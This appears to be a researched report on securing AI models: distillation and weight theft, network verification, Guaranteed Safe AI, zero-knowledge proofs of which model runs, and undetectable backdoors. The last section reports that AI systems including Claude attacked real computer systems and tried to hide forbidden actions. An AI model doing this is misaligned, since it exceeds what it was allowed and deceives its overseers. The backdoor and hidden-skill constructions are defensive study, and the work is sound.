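A thief who has copied the weights can train away the model's refusals, but would have to find or create suitable data to add knowledge the model never had.

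A distilled copy has its own weights, so it inherits the original's safeguards only to the extent that the original's answers teach them. People who copy a model usually want its abilities, so they have little reason to collect its refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can also weaken refusals that the student model already had. Students from several model families became better at the tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The format of the training prompts affected how much their refusals weakened.

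Other experiments had mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained models. In one test, the students leaked private information in 50% of attempts to extract it, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. But the students expressed stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts, and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models refused 0.5%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger or more capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students.

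Safeguards can carry over from a teacher model to its student when the developer tries to transfer them. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused almost everything, including harmless requests, but the student learned its safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests too often. Students can also pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios* describes earlier work in which a student acquired a teacher's hidden tendencies from data unrelated to them, and notes that evaluations of distillation tend to measure abilities without checking for this.

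This evidence supports the developers' warning that copies may lack safeguards, but not the claim that copies always lack them. It also suggests that filtering the original model's training data limits what a copier can take, because the model can't pass on facts it never learned. The copy may still have learned those facts from its own training data, which the original developer doesn't control.

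## Proofs about a model's behaviour and about which model is running

Tests of a filter or a trained safeguard show how it did on the cases tried, whereas a proof covers every case in its scope, including those nobody thought of. Two kinds of claim about a deployed model are worth proving. One is that the model has some property, for example that its output stays below a limit for a given range of inputs. The other is that a particular answer came from a particular model. A customer needs both, because a proof about one model doesn't help someone who is unknowingly using another.

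### Certificates for a range of inputs

A specification says what must be true of a network's output, and for which inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it in this form:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

Here f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs and ψ is the condition on the output. A certificate is a proof that the network meets the specification. Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, which requires an image classifier to keep its label when each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε.

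The simplest certificates use interval arithmetic. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so these two subtractions prove that the output lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for every input in these ranges.

In a larger network, the verifier does this layer by layer. To find a neuron's lowest possible value, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For the highest possible value, it does the reverse.

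Such a proof holds even if an attacker knows every weight, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker can use gradients to search the permitted range but won't find an output above 0.7. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that range, such as x₁ = 1.2, and it no longer applies once a thief has retrained the weights.

Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds in deeper networks. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the second layer adds these results. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4 for the output, but the output is always twice the first input, so its true range is −2 to 2. The computed range is too wide because the method treats the two intermediate results as independent. A more precise method called CROWN bounds each neuron with straight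 lines and traces these bounds back to the original inputs, which preserves the dependence between intermediate results.

If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier can split the problem into cases. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, with the specification that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the specification. But the second term is 0 when x is positive or zero, and the first term is 0 when x is negative, so the output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the specification. A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually either prove a specification or find an input that violates it, but n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. The general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

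### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of verification tools compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year, on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. Some of the networks were:

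| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated small aircraft | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turn advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't alter its label |
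| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The table gives the sizes of the networks in the problem sets, but possibly no tool solved every problem for the largest, VGG-16. VGG-16 has been in the competition since 2022, so the maximum network size has not increased for years. The smallest LLaMA model has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and about 90,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which are the closest in design to a language model.

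Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds. Splitting the weights across two GPUs cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the results. In the most thorough type of verification, though, the verifier's own settings for each neuron took up more memory than the weights did.

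Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. For one set of problems, Kaulen trained classifiers for small colour photographs with the best available methods:

| Largest change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct, with a proof that no such change alters the label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
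| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Even with 1,000 seconds for each photograph, α,β-CROWN reached no answer on 5% of the 60,000 problems from which Kaulen chose the set.

These methods are far from covering a chatbot, as the sentence classifiers show. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns the sentence into an embedding, and the classifier receives 30 numbers derived from it. The verifier checks a box of values around the embeddings of some generated paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model that made the embeddings, and other paraphrases may fall outside the box. The classifiers' designers suggest using verified models as filters for larger systems.

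The verifiers can be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94 and a new tool called Agate had 955, many of them the result of a late programming error. Rounding is another problem, because many of the tools assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on hardware that rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to write out its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it.

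That would also help people trust AI-written software. Vibecheck came second. Anthropic's Claude did most of the work on it over two months, directed by two researchers at Stony Brook University.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof that an output lies between 0.3 and 0.7 matters only if that range is safe in the real world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme to prove things about consequences. It has three parts:

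1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
2. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

One of their simpler examples is an AI system that translates a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to be free of certain types of security flaws. The world model only has to cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Their other examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and an AI system that manages the climate. These would need world models of homes, the human body or the whole atmosphere.

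The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. This is one reason to approve a system for short periods and recheck it before it continues.

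The main objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm. Dalrymple's group raises it with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system starts optimising for it, which the system could do by making it harder to complain.

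Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are narrow, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens or that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. Sometimes a whole system is easier to specify than its parts. It is hard to define correct recognition of a pedestrian, for instance, but fairly easy to say that a car must not hit one. Developers could also use specifications stricter than necessary, or several at once, and AI systems could help to write and criticise them. They also argue that most approaches to safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to theirs.

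The narrow examples are convincing, but they don't cover the general-purpose chatbot, so they leave the objection mostly unanswered. The last reply is only partly right. The written lists behind Anthropic's filters are specifications of a sort, and they have gaps too, but nobody presents those filters as a proof. A mistake in a formal specification is more dangerous if people rely on the word "guaranteed" and stop looking for failures.

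Critics also doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough world model. Dalrymple's group replies that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. Such a system would need an accurate model of the world, so if those scenarios are possible, accurate models must be too. However, the programme needs a model that people can read and check, and they may be unable to do either with an AI system's internal model. The group acknowledges that models of human behaviour may have to be less accurate to stay readable.

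It suggests listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. This has the same drawback as wide intervals. If a pedestrian might run in any direction at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that a car can safely move at all.

Later work has tried to learn the world model and verify it together. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a simplified symbolic version of its model as it learns, so that a verifier can reason about that version and detect when reality differs from it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction doesn't make a world model safe. A mistake in what the system observes or remembers can still lead to a dangerous action, and the system may then learn from the result.

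How much of such a guarantee would survive a leak of the weights depends on where the verifier is. Some versions of the programme prove something about the network itself, and that proof would still hold for an unaltered copy. In others, the verifier examines each proposed action and blocks those it can't prove safe. Dalrymple and colleagues don't then require the AI system to be built in a particular way, or anyone to understand it. But a thief would run the stolen weights without the verifier, just as they would without a filter.

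### Proofs about software and proofs about networks

Proofs about ordinary software advanced quickly in 2026. In 2024, Dalrymple's group had described such proofs as burdensome and reliant on highly specialised labour, and had expected AI to take over much of the work. AI models have since begun to do so. The software around a language model is a good candidate for such proofs, because much of what it should do is easy to specify.

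Suppose a service refuses to answer whenever its filter gives a request a score above 0.7. A developer could prove that no request with a higher score ever reaches the model. They could similarly prove that a key broker never releases a decryption key without checking a signature, or that a server never exceeds its upload limit. Each proof would rule out a class of programming errors, like the one that let extra tokens past Anthropic's early filter. But these proofs wouldn't show that the filter gives harmful requests a high score, because that depends on the filter's weights. Software proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as specified, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware.

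Programmers write software in parts, each with a clear, checkable purpose, but training produces billions of numbers without such a plan. If researchers could work out what each part of a network does, they might be able to prove things about it piece by piece. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a small step in this direction by extending findings about a network's internal mechanisms from single inputs to a bounded range of similar inputs, for small language models up to the scale of GPT-2.

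Fully explaining a large model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand these mechanisms fully, but now focuses on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

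Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis and thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, understanding what a neuron usually responds to is much weaker than proving that the network will never behave in a particular way.

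### Proving which model produced an answer

The second kind of claim is about which model is running. A provider could have one model audited and then serve customers a cheaper one. If the provider published the weights, anyone could check by rerunning the calculation. A provider that keeps its weights secret can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the calculation is correct without revealing them.

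The provider starts by publishing a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. With a good commitment, outsiders can't work back from the string to the weights, and the provider can't later find different weights that match it.

The provider then has to prove that the committed weights produced the answer. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which a random test can check with little computation. Suppose a layer has the weight matrix W, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and its input is (4, 5). The correct output is (13, 19). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 7 and 2, and combines the outputs: 7 × 13 + 2 × 19 = 129. Combining the rows of W in the same way gives (16, 13), and multiplying that by the input gives 16 × 4 + 13 × 5 = 129, which matches. If the provider had claimed (13, 20), the first total would have been 131, exposing the error.

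A dishonest provider passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error, which is extremely unlikely when they come from a large enough range. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier never sees W or the combined rows. The provider uses a type of commitment that lets it prove such totals without revealing the weights.

*NanoZK* (2026) builds this up into a proof for a whole model, one layer at a time:

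1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights as the model's identity.
2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt, and also commits to the hidden state after every layer.
3. For each layer, it proves that the committed weights turn one committed state into the next.
4. The customer compares the commitment to the weights with the published identity, then checks every layer's proof. A single failure means rejecting the answer.

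Each layer has its own proof, so many machines can work on the proofs at once. For the model sizes tested, a layer's proof is about 7 kilobytes.

The other systems vary widely in speed. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which produces a proof of about 101 kilobytes. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tests the DeepProve system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives results for the older zkLLM. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives results for a system built to prove how a model was trained.

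| System | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds |
| DeepProve, on 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| DeepProve, on 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A model with 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

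The rows can't be used to rank the systems because they come from different hardware and different tests. They show that proofs of computation can handle models with billions of parameters, far larger than verifiers of behaviour can handle. Proving that a calculation happened means following it once, for one input, whereas a robustness certificate has to cover every input in a range.

Proving time also grows more slowly than the size of the model or the length of the text. In the zkLLMPoT tests, a model 104 times as large took 8.3 times as long. With DeepProve, eight times as much text took about 1.8 times as long. Matrix multiplications take less of the proving time than softmax, which alone took 56% to 64% of it in the models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Softmax isn't a matrix multiplication, so the random test above doesn't apply to it.

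A GPU runs a model of that size on 512 tokens in well under a second, so waiting most of a minute for a proof of every answer would be impractical for a chat service. The proof also has to cover how the software chose each token, because otherwise the provider could run the right model and then pick an unlikely token. Fixing the random seed in advance, as in the method for detecting hidden data in answers, would deal with this.

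*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a much faster alternative. The provider commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds. The customer then asks to see the numbers along one path through the network and checks that they are consistent with each other, which takes about 12 milliseconds. This would very probably catch a provider that had swapped the whole model, but changes to a few neurons might go undetected through many such checks.

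This method isn't zero-knowledge, because the proof, which is about 3.4 megabytes, includes the weights and activations along the path. A customer who requested enough proofs could presumably assemble much of the model, so a provider that wants to keep its weights secret would have to limit these checks to an auditor it trusts.

### Attestation and attested audits

Attestation can also show which model is running if the hardware's signed statement includes a hash of the weights, which the customer compares with a published one. This takes almost no extra time and works for the largest models. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with access to the machine, since researchers have forged such statements. A zero-knowledge proof would still be sound if the provider had full physical access to the servers, because it relies on mathematics that the provider can't tamper with.

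Either method can connect an audit to the model that customers use. In an attested audit, the developer loads its encrypted weights into protected hardware and the auditor loads its encrypted tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement containing a hash of the weights, a hash of the test program and the results. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the tests, so it can't train the model to pass them. When the provider later serves customers, each session's attestation includes a hash of the weights in use. If it matches the hash from the audit, both customers and the auditor know that the model being served is the one that passed.

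Zero-knowledge proofs suit audits better than everyday use, because the developer only has to generate the proofs once. At 50 seconds per question, proving a model's answers to 1,000 test questions would take about 14 hours on one machine. That is slow but feasible, at least for a model with one or two billion parameters. It might make sense to use zero-knowledge proofs for audits and attestation for ordinary answers.

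### Backdoors that no test can find

Even a perfectly attested audit shows only how the model performed on the auditor's tests. It can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor from any efficient test. Whoever knows the secret can slightly alter any input to get the output they want.

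They gave two main constructions, which rest on different assumptions. The first works for any classifier but hides the backdoor only from people who can query the model but can't see its weights. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key, so even a huge number of test queries would be very unlikely to trigger the backdoor. The construction assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe.

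The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It applies when the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest trainer draws the first layer's weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a hidden pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem related to those behind some modern encryption, and the proof assumes that no efficient method for solving it exists. A variant for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis. Developers train every layer of a large language model, so the second construction doesn't cover these models directly.

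Robustness certificates hold whatever the trainer intended, but if the backdoor is undetectable, no fast verifier can certify even the honest networks that this training method produces. A certificate proves that no small change can alter an image's label, which rules out any backdoor that works through such a change. A fast verifier that could certify the honest networks would therefore reveal the backdoored ones by failing to certify them. Developers who want certificates have to use a training method that makes them possible, as Kaulen did, and accept the loss of accuracy.

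A proof about training could also help. The second construction works only if the trainer secretly chooses the "random" numbers used in training, so a customer could rule it out with a zero-knowledge proof that those numbers came from a source the trainer didn't control. zkLLMPoT is an early step towards proving how a developer trained a large model. Even with such a proof, an attacker might still plant a backdoor through the training data.

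A paper from October 2026 applied the idea to abilities. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ с ножом за спиной*, reports that its researchers used cryptography to lock a skill inside a small network, so that neither testing nor retraining brought it out without the secret key, even for an examiner who had all the weights. The network was bulky, with about 2 billion parameters, of which only 1.9 million were nonzero, and Antipov notes that this odd structure could reveal that something was hidden. The researchers built the lock deliberately, so the work doesn't suggest that models develop such locks by themselves. But it means that auditors who fail to bring out a dangerous ability can't rule it out unless they also know where the weights came from.

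### Whether safety is a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection to looking for safety in the weights. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, compares a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) highlighted this comparison.

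Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text is harmless, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model is not given. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes phishing emails would be to have it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about disinformation, which often consists of true statements in a misleading context, and about biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker would ask also come up in ordinary biology. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, such as in the software that scans incoming email.

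This argument is persuasive for tasks whose harm depends on facts the model doesn't have. It also explains why the Guaranteed Safe AI programme needs a world model, since a specification covering only the network's outputs can't distinguish a phishing email from an honest one. But the essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that general rules favouring either are unhelpful.

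Several of the properties discussed so far are properties of the weights. These include whether a network's output can exceed 0.7 for a given range of inputs and whether it contains a backdoor. They also include whether it can recite a particular book, or answer questions about a technique that the developer removed from its training data, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the answer. Anyone who copies the model copies all of these properties. How much they matter depends on the context. A gap in a model's knowledge of virology doesn't protect anyone from phishing, and it protects the public less if another model without that gap is free to download.

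The essay's argument has also weakened as models have become agents. In 2024 a chatbot usually saw only what its user typed. An agent that reads files, opens web pages and runs programs has much more of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model would lack. It can also do harm that nobody asked for. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both the circumstances and the model's own tendencies contributed to those cases, which a filter that looks only for malicious users would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument applied less strongly to failures other than misuse, and developers can search a model's weights for a tendency to hide forbidden actions and try to change it.
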